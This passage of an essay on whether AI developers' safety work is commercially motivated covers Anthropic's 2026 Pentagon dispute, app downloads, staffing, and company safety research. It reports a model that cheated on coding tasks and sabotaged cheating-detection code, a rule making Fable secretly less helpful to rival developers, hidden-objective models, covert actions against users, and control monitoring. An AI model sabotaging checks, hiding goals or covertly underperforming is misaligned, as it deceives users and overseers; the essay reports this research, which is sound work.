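The commercial lesson for other developers depends on why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the limits had been in place for two years without any complaint about security, and that a senior Pentagon official told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal the day after the formal designation. If she is right, a developer that quietly insisted on the same limits might lose only a contract. The appeals court instead attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation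 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. If the court is right, insisting on the limits could be enough for the government to exclude a supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's wish for control, arguing that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander could hardly rely on that in battle. But the government presented no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. Lin found that it could not shut the model down, change it or see the military's requests, so its limits were only written terms.

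The technology industry worries that the appeals ruling will affect other suppliers. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply chain risk. If so, a profit-seeking developer that sells to the military has even less reason to restrict how officials use its models.

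The Pentagon started replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. By September 10, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow.

### The contracts that rivals won

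Anthropic's competitors accepted broader terms. xAI agreed in February to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the move against Anthropic. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Google had also signed one and promised to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

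| Developer | Pentagon agreement in 2025 | Position on military use in 2026 | Offer to civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Refused two uses | 40% discount from October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Accepted all lawful uses, with stated limits | Usage-based discount from September 2026 |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Reportedly accepted any lawful government use | $0.47 per agency, due to expire in November 2026 |
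| xAI | Up to $200 million | Accepted all lawful uses | $0.42 per agency for 18 months from September 2025 |

OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits partly by using its own safeguards and running the models only in the cloud. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked.

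If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits as long as the supplier did not claim the final say over lawful uses. OpenAI would then have protected the sale and some of its safety policy. If Amodei is right, the limits were mostly for show. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the full contract and how the military uses the models. OpenAI gave up much less than Anthropic to keep its stated limits, but winning the contract doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about harm.

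### When weak safeguards shut down a product

The government can also stop a developer from selling to other customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* (2026), a technique that allegedly bypassed these safeguards appeared on the social network X the next day.

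On June 12, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, which Anthropic had at first withheld from the public. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers worldwide. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

The possibility of such an order gives even a profit-seeking developer a strong reason to make its safeguards harder to bypass. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day and a shutdown would last 10 days. Lowering the chance of a shutdown from 10% to 5% would save an average of $25 million, so it would be worth spending $20 million to do it. Because no safeguard is perfect, the saving is less certain if officials order shutdowns over weaknesses that the developer considers trivial.

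The Next Web concluded that being the safety-conscious laboratory had made Anthropic a target. That fits the February dispute with the Pentagon better than the June order. In February, the government objected to limits on its own use of Anthropic's models, whereas in June its stated complaint was that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

### Civilian agencies and the October discount

Civilian agencies returned to Claude after the March injunction. On October 27, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, agreed to a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase. The discount also covers state and local governments. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the agreement will save the government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the discount, governments would pay $1.5 billion for services with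 a list price of $2.5 billion.

Anthropic also reported that use of Claude at federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. But the previous agreement had offered Claude for Government at $1 per user (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Growth at that price shows that agencies found Claude useful, but it doesn't show that they would pay extra for its safety. OpenAI had also recently moved from a flat fee to a discount based on usage (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*), so Anthropic's terms were not a special reward.

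Anthropic's announcement indicates what the company thinks officials want. It lists Claude's security authorizations and describes two government teams that used its models. A state technology team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in 8 minutes instead of the usual two or three days, and a federal team used Mythos to find and fix a serious flaw that human testers had missed. The announcement does not offer refusal training or research on catastrophic risks as a reason to buy.

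### Why the return depends on who governs

Different parts of the same government can treat a supplier very differently. In the spring, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, news reports that Lin cited in her ruling said that one of its own agencies, the National Security Agency, had begun using Mythos. The agency apparently wanted the model's cybersecurity abilities enough to overlook the dispute.

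State governments can also disagree with the federal government. In June 2026, California gave all its agencies access to Claude at half price, despite the federal designation (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). The low price may have mattered more to California than Anthropic's safety policies, but those policies did not prevent the sale.

Anthropic has told investors that it could lose government business because of its views on safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's securities filing mentions possible investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic also said it expects to continue its political advocacy. The warning does not show how much business the company would give up before changing course.

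A change of government can change which safety measures are profitable, even if the developer's technology stays the same. A profit-seeking developer would keep paying for security and reliability under almost any administration, but would drop its limits on government use when they became too expensive.

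## The commercial value of a safety reputation

A safety reputation is a widespread belief that a developer takes more care than its rivals to prevent harm. It matters most for things people cannot check themselves, such as what the developer would do if it found something dangerous in its own laboratory. A developer that drops a safety limit may lose the trust of people who chose it because of that limit.

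A reputation for safety may let a developer charge higher prices, recruit more easily, attract patient investors and get favorable press, all of which add to the commercial return on its safety work.

### What people will pay for a safer model

Direct evidence of what people would pay for safer AI is scarce. Economists often measure demand for a product's features with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose or rate products that differ in several ways. Ash, Capozza and Galletta ran one with 1,989 people in the United States for *Demand for Conversational AI*, and found that privacy affected how much people wanted a chatbot and that interest rose sharply when the chatbot was free. But privacy protects the buyer, and people may place quite a different value on safety features that protect others, such as a chatbot's refusal to help a criminal.

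Shoppers sometimes favor products that claim to spare others from harm. *Beware safety-washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, cites a survey in which over half of consumers were more inclined to buy meat, dairy and eggs with labels claiming that the food was natural or that the animals had been treated well. But the shoppers were responding to the label, and many had no way to know how the animals had lived.

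The essay uses "safety-washing" to mean misleading people into believing that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. A company might set up a safety team and promote it in the media but give it little power. If that is enough to win approval, the company has less reason to do the expensive safety work. The value of a safety reputation therefore gives a profit-seeking developer a reason to be careful only to the extent that outsiders can tell careful developers from those that merely look careful.

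Claude's higher price may reflect its ability as much as Anthropic's reputation. A study could separate the two effects by offering buyers the same model under the names of two developers, one with a better reputation for safety, and comparing what buyers would pay under each name.

### Why researchers join and leave

Few people know how to build the most advanced models, so a reputation that attracts them is valuable. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each accept $300,000 a year less to work for a developer they trusted on safety. The developer would save $300 million a year, and a profit-seeking developer would spend up to that amount each year to keep their trust.

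Anthropic has competed very well for staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks research and engineering staff through public information. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported earlier figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which measured how many recent recruits each company still employed after two years.

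| Developer | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

Zeki's ratio partly measures growth. If two companies with 1,000 employees each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 2,200 people while the other hires 200, their ratios will be 22 and 2 even though their staff are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, against 27% at DeepMind. In SignalFire's figures, which avoid this problem, Anthropic is only two percentage points ahead of DeepMind.

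Movement between the companies favors Anthropic more clearly. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire said some of this was to be expected for a "hot new startup," but still found the difference striking.

These figures don't show why people moved. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and offers of large cash sums and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Nolan did not report safety as a reason. Zeki's researchers suspected that stricter rules on publishing research had also made DeepMind less attractive.

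Some signs suggest that Anthropic's staff care about more than pay. When Meta made enormous offers to researchers in 2025, Amodei refused to match them. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that people were staying anyway. They may have stayed for the mission, but Anthropic's shares were also rising in value, so staying could have been more profitable than leaving.

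Employees who join a developer because of its focus on safety can also resign over safety concerns. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon made international news by resigning over safety, and in November he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed." A developer that employs many people who care about safety has a financial reason to avoid such departures, whatever its leaders believe about safety.

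### What investors accepted

Patient investors make it easier for a developer to fund work that pays off slowly. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that the law requires it to balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. On most other matters, the founders hold 50.1% of the vote.

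Investors bought the shares on these terms. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, although Nolan reported that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. The promise to balance profit against safety did not deter investors, but the valuations are not evidence that they paid extra for it. Many probably wanted a share in Claude's rapid growth and would have accepted almost any form of governance. Shareholders can also sell at any time, so buying the shares did not commit them to patience.

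The risks Anthropic lists in its filing show that it considers its reputation valuable. Nolan includes damage to Amodei's reputation among the notable business risks in the filing. Damage to one executive's reputation would matter less to investors if customers and recruits did not rely on that reputation.

### Thompson's case for sincere self-interest

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks Anthropic's belief in its own good intentions is a commercial strength. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) begins with sympathy for the cynics who call the company's warnings marketing. In April 2026, Anthropic called its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for the public, but two months later it released a version of the model called Fable. Thompson nonetheless found Fable so impressive that he could believe the earlier caution was justified.

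Thompson also found Anthropic's conduct "quite understandable" in business terms. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on models that cheaper competitors, mostly Chinese, soon imitate. To make a lasting profit, a developer has to build a direct relationship with users and stay ahead of its imitators. He argues that Anthropic does both in the name of safety.

Thompson's most telling example is a rule Anthropic announced with Fable. Fable would secretly become less helpful to anyone using it to develop advanced language models. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, and estimated that the rule would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later said Fable would instead openly pass such requests to an older model. Thompson did not blame Anthropic for declining to help its competitors, but he thought the original rule reflected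 a belief that nobody else should be building such models.

Thompson thinks these justifications work because the company "really believes" them. He argues that OpenAI lost its lead partly because its research staff and consumer business were in conflict, and many of its people left for Anthropic. Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to build an extremely powerful technology while seeing themselves as the people careful enough to be trusted with it. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and has often been right. Thompson respects how well this works but also fears it, because people convinced of their good intentions can use them to justify a great deal.

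Thompson may be right that Anthropic is sincere, but this kind of sincerity does not yet amount to commitment. People who believe that their company's success makes the world safer will rarely see a conflict between safety and profit. If a real conflict came, they might give up the profit, or they might find a safety reason to keep it. We can't tell from the rule against helping rivals which they would do, because a profit-seeking developer would have liked that rule just as much. Anthropic put revenue at risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but Thompson reads even that as another sign that the company wants the final say over how people use its technology.

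### Warnings that frighten the public

Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI may appeal to the people it most wants to impress but put off everyone else. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that the warnings look like diligence to engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, but suggest to the general public that AI is unsafe.

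Gioino draws on the history of airline advertising. By the 1930s, US airlines avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, open water and maintenance work because these might remind travelers of a crash. Pan Am broke with this caution in the 1980s by advertising its security while terrorists were threatening flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Gioino cites an aviation security expert who says the disaster finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe" in its marketing.

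Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a narrator asked whether people could trust AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he first took it for satire. Gioino thinks ordinary viewers came away picturing a grim future that every AI company was helping to create.

Polls show that many Americans distrust AI, but they don't show that Anthropic's warnings are the cause. In a Gallup survey that Gioino cites, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good. Amodei blames the distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised. People also have their own reasons to worry, such as the risk of losing their jobs.

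Even if Gioino is right, the warnings could be profitable for Anthropic. Fear of AI hurts all developers, but the developer that gives the warning gets most of the reputation for taking the danger seriously. Suppose a warning campaign costs the industry $1 billion in sales, including $200 million of Anthropic's, but wins Anthropic $300 million of business from its rivals. A profit-seeking developer in Anthropic's position would run the campaign. If the public didn't distinguish between developers, Anthropic would gain nothing to offset its loss.

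### The rush to download Claude

The public did distinguish between developers in February 2026, when Anthropic's refusal to lift its two limits on military use brought it "intense mainstream media coverage and a wave of public support," according to Fast Company's *This App Just Shot to #1* (2026). Buying that much publicity through advertising would have been very expensive.

Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on February 28, the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). During the following week, more than a million people signed up for Claude each day, Anthropic told Fortune (2026). Claude was also the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries.

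Outside estimates confirm the surge. On March 2, Americans downloaded Claude's mobile app about 149,000 times and ChatGPT's about 124,000 times, according to data from the research firm Appfigures cited in AI News Hub's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026). Anthropic said daily sign-ups had tripled since November, as Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) reported, but that figure includes growth from well before the dispute.

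At the same time, US users uninstalled OpenAI's ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026), another firm that measures app use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday. Many of these users were angry that OpenAI had just agreed to supply the Pentagon.

Downloads alone would not have made up for what Anthropic stood to lose. If a million people a day had signed up for a week, and 3% of them had paid $20 a month for a year, they would have brought in about $50 million, a quarter of the Pentagon agreement's maximum value. Anthropic would have needed about 40 such weeks to replace $2 billion in revenue. Publicity and staff loyalty may have been worth much more than the subscriptions, but nobody outside the company can estimate their value. Anthropic warned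 investors in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if it won in court.

### Judging an act by what the developer expected

Even if the refusal turned out to be profitable, it could still be good evidence of commitment, because a developer decides before it knows the result. The relevant net cost is the one the developer could reasonably have expected when it made the decision.

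Imagine that a developer can accept a contract worth $200 million in profit or refuse it on safety grounds. It thinks there is a 20% chance that refusing will win public support and bring in business worth $500 million. Refusing therefore has an expected gain of $100 million but gives up $200 million, for an expected loss of $100 million. If a developer committed to safety refuses anyway and the public does support it, it ends up $300 million better off than if it had signed. Critics may then wrongly conclude that it refused for the money, even though a developer that cared only about profit would have signed given those odds.

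The outcome of a decision can also make a developer look more principled than it was. Suppose another company had put the chance of public support at 60%. It would have expected to gain $300 million by refusing the contract, and would have refused for that reason. If the support never came, it would lose $200 million and appear to have given up the money on principle.

Only part of what Anthropic expected in February is known. It knew of Hegseth's threats, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the government's responses could be "crippling." On March 1, Axios still considered the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Part of Anthropic's reward also depended on OpenAI signing its own agreement, which prompted the protest against ChatGPT. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's stand before OpenAI signed, according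 to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could have hoped for sympathy, but it could hardly have counted on gaining customers through its main rival's actions.

In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach makes a similar case about an earlier decision. In November 2023, in the few days between dismissing Altman and reinstating him, OpenAI's board offered Amodei Altman's job or a merger with Anthropic. Amodei declined both. Dubach calls this the most expensive signal of credibility he could have sent, because OpenAI was then the most valuable AI company in the world. Anthropic has since become enormously valuable too, but Amodei couldn't have known it would. But his refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ambitious founder might also have preferred keeping control of his own company to taking over one in turmoil.

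Once the public has rewarded an act, repeating it reveals less about the developer. After the events of February, any developer could expect some public support for a similar refusal. If the company in the example now put the chance of that support at 50%, its expected gain from refusing would be $250 million. That is more than the contract is worth, so a profit-seeking developer would also refuse.

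An observer should give a refusal less weight once developers expect to be rewarded for it. If 60% of committed developers and 10% of profit-seeking ones would make the first refusal, it raises the estimated probability that a developer is committed from 50% to about 86%, as before. If the reward then leads 70% of committed developers and 50% of profit-seeking ones to make the next refusal, that refusal raises the estimate only to about 89%. With the original percentages, the estimate would have reached 97%.

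### How people judge good deeds that pay

Experiments suggest that people take rewards into account when they judge a good deed, and that they sometimes judge rewarded deeds too harshly. Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that payment encourages good deeds less when others are watching, because it makes the person's motives look worse. *Doing Good or Doing Well* (Ariely, Bracha and Meier, 2009) tested this with Princeton University students, who could earn money for a charity by repeatedly pressing keys on a keyboard. Some students worked in private, while others had to tell the group afterward how they had done. Some also earned money for themselves. As predicted, this personal payment was less effective at increasing effort in public than in private.

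The students in that experiment were protecting their own image. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, studied observers instead. In one of their four experiments, people read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to impress her. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, another that she worked at a coffee shop, and a third read both versions. According to Hot Air's *When doing good means you're bad* (2014), people who read only about the shelter rated the man's morality at 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 9, lower than those who read only about the coffee shop. He was equally selfish in both stories, and at the shelter he also helped people in need.

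Newman and Cain argue that people judge the two men by different comparisons. A good deed with a selfish motive reminds people of someone who would have done it for nothing, so the man at the shelter looks bad by comparison. The man at the coffee shop doesn't make people think of charity, so they don't ask why he wasn't more generous.

In another of their experiments, participants rated Gap, a clothing retailer that gave half of the profits from a line of products to fight diseases including malaria. The ratings were poor when the researchers reminded participants that Gap kept the other half. They improved when the researchers also asked participants to consider that Gap did not have to give anything, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*.

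Six later experiments by Sebastian Hafenbrädl of IESE Business School, with more than 4,700 participants, support the general effect. He argues that people see praise and admiration as rewards worth protecting, so they object when someone tries to collect them through generosity that requires little sacrifice.

### From volunteers to AI developers

The Gap experiment is the closest of these to an AI developer's position, and it shows how easily opinions can shift. A developer that profits from careful work looks hypocritical next to an organization that would give up everything for safety, but generous next to one that does no safety work. Few people will compare it with a profit-seeking developer in the same market unless prompted.

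Ariely and colleagues' result is harder to apply to a company. The students in their study were embarrassed to look greedy in front of their peers. A board of directors may care about the company's image only because it affects sales, and most people already expect companies to want a profit. The effect may be stronger for a developer whose staff joined out of conviction, since they have their own reputations to protect.

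The participants in these experiments were also judging strangers or a familiar clothing brand, usually from a short description. People who choose an AI model may keep using one that works well even if they think the company that makes it is hypocritical. The rush to Claude shows that they can also reward a company generously when its sacrifice looks real, at least while the dispute is in the news.

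Punishing people for profiting from good deeds can do harm. Dan Pallotta ran a company that organized fundraising events for charities and earned $400,000 a year. After his salary became widely known, criticism of it helped drive the company out of business. Revenue from one fundraiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million, according to a newspaper column cited by Time. If customers treated AI developers the same way, a profit-seeking developer would have less reason to pay for safety work.

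## Safety research that customers do not pay for

Customers, courts, governments or recruits reward much of the safety work described so far. But the leading developers also study dangers that few customers ask about, such as a model learning to deceive the people who train it. If that research brings no commercial return, it is much better evidence of commitment to safety than refusal training or red-teaming.

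### What three companies published, and what they stood to gain

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for papers on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published it on the company's website, or if its first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted each into the research area that fitted it best.

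They then considered three incentives a company might have to work in each area. The first was reputation, which helps attract staff and customers. The second was regulation, since some research makes it easier to comply with present or future rules. The third was usefulness, meaning the research also improves the product. Human feedback, the largest area, had already turned GPT-3 into a product businesses wanted to buy.

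| Area | Papers | Effect on the product | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Much more helpful models | No large decline |
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 19 (24%) | Indirect, through better understanding | No large decline |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Use in higher-stakes settings | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Some lessons for building abler models | No large decline |
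| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Possibly less useful agents | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | More dependable answers | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Little in the near term | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Little | Some growth |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | Little | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that cooperate better | Continued neglect |
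| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little, beyond wider use | Some growth |

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis, so their forecast is a rough estimate of how much research companies would do for commercial reasons alone. If a company does much more in an area than the forecast implies, it may have another motive, or the area may bring a commercial return that Delaney and colleagues missed.

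Counting papers misses the research that companies do not publish. A company may keep a technique secret because it would help competitors or attackers. It has the most reason to hide its most profitable findings, so its published papers may make its research look less commercial than it is.

### Model organisms

The forecast was least accurate for model organisms. These are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it and test remedies, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little to gain from this research. Publicity about deceptive models might alarm people, and the evidence might encourage new regulation. A company that had shown how its models could go wrong might also look negligent if they later did go wrong.

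Researchers at all three companies have worked on the subject since. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. That June, OpenAI showed that training a model to give bad advice in one narrow field could make it behave badly in others, and that training it on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. Google DeepMind staff helped write another study of the same effect, although its lead authors worked elsewhere. In November, Anthropic reported that after learning to cheat on programming tasks, a model sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

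Three company-led studies in a year is a clear increase from one paper in 31 months. But the companies now publish more research overall, so this area's share of it may have grown less than the number of studies.

These companies may simply care about the danger. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue regardless of incentives. But the research also brought returns that the forecast missed. Anthropic used its earlier study of models with hidden instructions to help sell Claude. It also applied a remedy from the November study when training Claude, which had commercial value because a programming assistant that fakes its test results is hard to sell.

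Model organisms may also help a developer justify releasing a product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" for one step in its argument that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. Such evidence is useful to a developer that has to explain its risk assessments to regulators, even if the developer cares only about profit.

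The hidden objective exercise is harder to explain commercially than the work on cheating. Four teams practiced finding a fault that no customer had reported, in a model that nobody would buy. The exercise still brought Anthropic attention from researchers it wants to hire, so its net cost was probably lower than the amount spent.

### The rest of the forecast

Multi-agent safety is the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact, such as pricing programs learning to collude. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect it partly because it would be hard to tell whose system had caused the harm. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published at least two papers on the subject, one about markets in which AI agents trade with one another and one about the possibility that many limited agents could together become as capable as one very powerful system. This is still a small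 amount of work, and it probably has a commercial use. In April 2025, Google introduced a protocol that lets agents from different companies communicate, and businesses will be reluctant to adopt it if the agents cheat one another.

The forecast held up well for safety by design, the search for new ways to build AI with strong guarantees, such as mathematical proofs. Most of the money has come from outside the AI developers. A UK government agency put £59 million into one version, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue another. Google DeepMind did publish CaMeL that year, a system that guarantees certain kinds of malicious text cannot hijack an agent. But CaMeL is a protective layer around an ordinary model, and it solves a problem that business customers already have.

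Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer. This research grew, as expected. Anthropic's risk report describes automated monitoring of how its models behave inside the company, and isolated computing environments that limit what they can do.

A profit-seeking developer would now want much of this research too, because the developer relies on its own models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A model that sabotaged that code would hurt Anthropic before anyone else. This benefit of safety research was easy to overlook in 2024, when models wrote little of their developers' code.

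Research on honesty and power-seeking also grew. In 2025, OpenAI studied why models confidently state falsehoods, and trained a model to confess when it had not followed its instructions. With Apollo Research, a British safety organization, it also trained models not to take secret actions against their users' wishes. In tests, the training cut the o3 model's rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4%. Customers have obvious reasons to want agents that do not lie about their work or secretly act against them.

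Efforts to remove dangerous knowledge from models are better evidence of commitment, because few customers want a less knowledgeable model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Delaney and colleagues had expected this to work less well than removing the knowledge from a finished model. Filtering takes effort and may make a model less useful to biologists. It can also protect a developer from lawsuits and government action, and OpenAI used it for models whose weights it gave away, since it could not add safeguards to them later. Even so, filtering mainly benefits people who will never be customers.

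### Do business incentives shape the research?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that business incentives increasingly determine what AI companies study. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. They identified 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability, with the help of an OpenAI model. If a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

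The company papers were mostly about training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words about problems that arise once people use a product, such as misinformation, persuasion and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4% of company papers mentioned any of these. Just six dealt with how models influence people's behavior, and none of those covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, which soon became a major subject of lawsuits.

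The universities did only slightly better, at 6%. They do not sell chatbots, so commercial incentives cannot be the main reason their researchers neglected these subjects. Strauss and colleagues offer a partial explanation: the companies hold the records of how people use their products and share very few of them.

Comparing subjects gives the commercial explanation more support. Overall, the universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper. On accuracy, which customers pay for, the universities published 28 papers and the companies published almost as many, 24. On misinformation, which mostly harms other people, the universities published 53 and the companies 8. Medicine does not fit the pattern, because the companies published only 9 papers to the universities' 53, even though hospitals would pay for a safer model. The counts are small and come from a keyword search, so this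 conclusion is tentative.

Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, the conviction that possible catastrophes from future AI deserve priority, which they regard as a distraction from present harms. But if conviction partly drives the companies' research, profit does not explain all of it. Someone can think a company is studying the wrong danger and still accept that it is sincere.

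### Safety that comes with a better model

Some safety properties improve whenever a developer builds a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is. The title means presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then combined these into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests so that the combined score varied as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

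They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. If two rankings of five models differed only in that the top two had swapped places, the correlation would be 90%. On every test, a higher score means a safer model.

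| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups of people alike | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists people's tricks for getting around refusals | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behavior in text games | −50% |
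| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety tests in the study were closely tied to capability. A developer that builds a bigger model to sell will usually do better on these tests without spending anything extra on safety. On the tests at the bottom of the table, more capable models tend to be more dangerous, so a developer has to spend money just to keep its results from getting worse.

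A safety score should therefore be compared with what an equally capable model would normally achieve. If a developer announces that its model's truthfulness score has risen from 60 to 70, but other models of the same ability score 69, only one point of the improvement needs an explanation other than capability. Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for citing results from part of a bias test as evidence of safety, when scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability.

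Companies that can afford the largest models can also afford more safety training, which would produce the same correlations even if capability itself did not make the models safer. Some safety work has buyers even when its correlation with capability is low. Business customers are willing to pay for resistance to manipulation, which developers had to work on separately because it did not improve with capability.

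Later work supports part of the finding. MASK, published in 2025 by several of the same researchers, tests whether a model will say something it does not believe when pressured to lie. Larger models were more factually accurate but no more honest. This result would be stronger confirmation if it came from an independent group. The 2024 figures may also be out of date for particular properties, because developers can change the pattern by working on a weakness. For instance, Anthropic's later screening models made Claude much harder to manipulate even as it became more capable.

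### Interpretability, the hard case

Interpretability is difficult to classify because the same discovery can both improve a product and help expose a dangerous model. Delaney and colleagues thought few customers would notice it, though it might attract technical staff and help companies comply with laws that require AI decisions to be explainable. They suggested that Anthropic's history and values might explain why it had written 12 of the interpretability papers.

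Since then, the product uses have become clearer. One example is the probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity as it works and can flag a dangerous request. Probes cost little to run because the model has already done most of the computing. Google DeepMind has used them to detect misuse of Gemini. In 2026, Anthropic described a screening system with probes that cost about one-fortieth as much to run as a comparable one without them.

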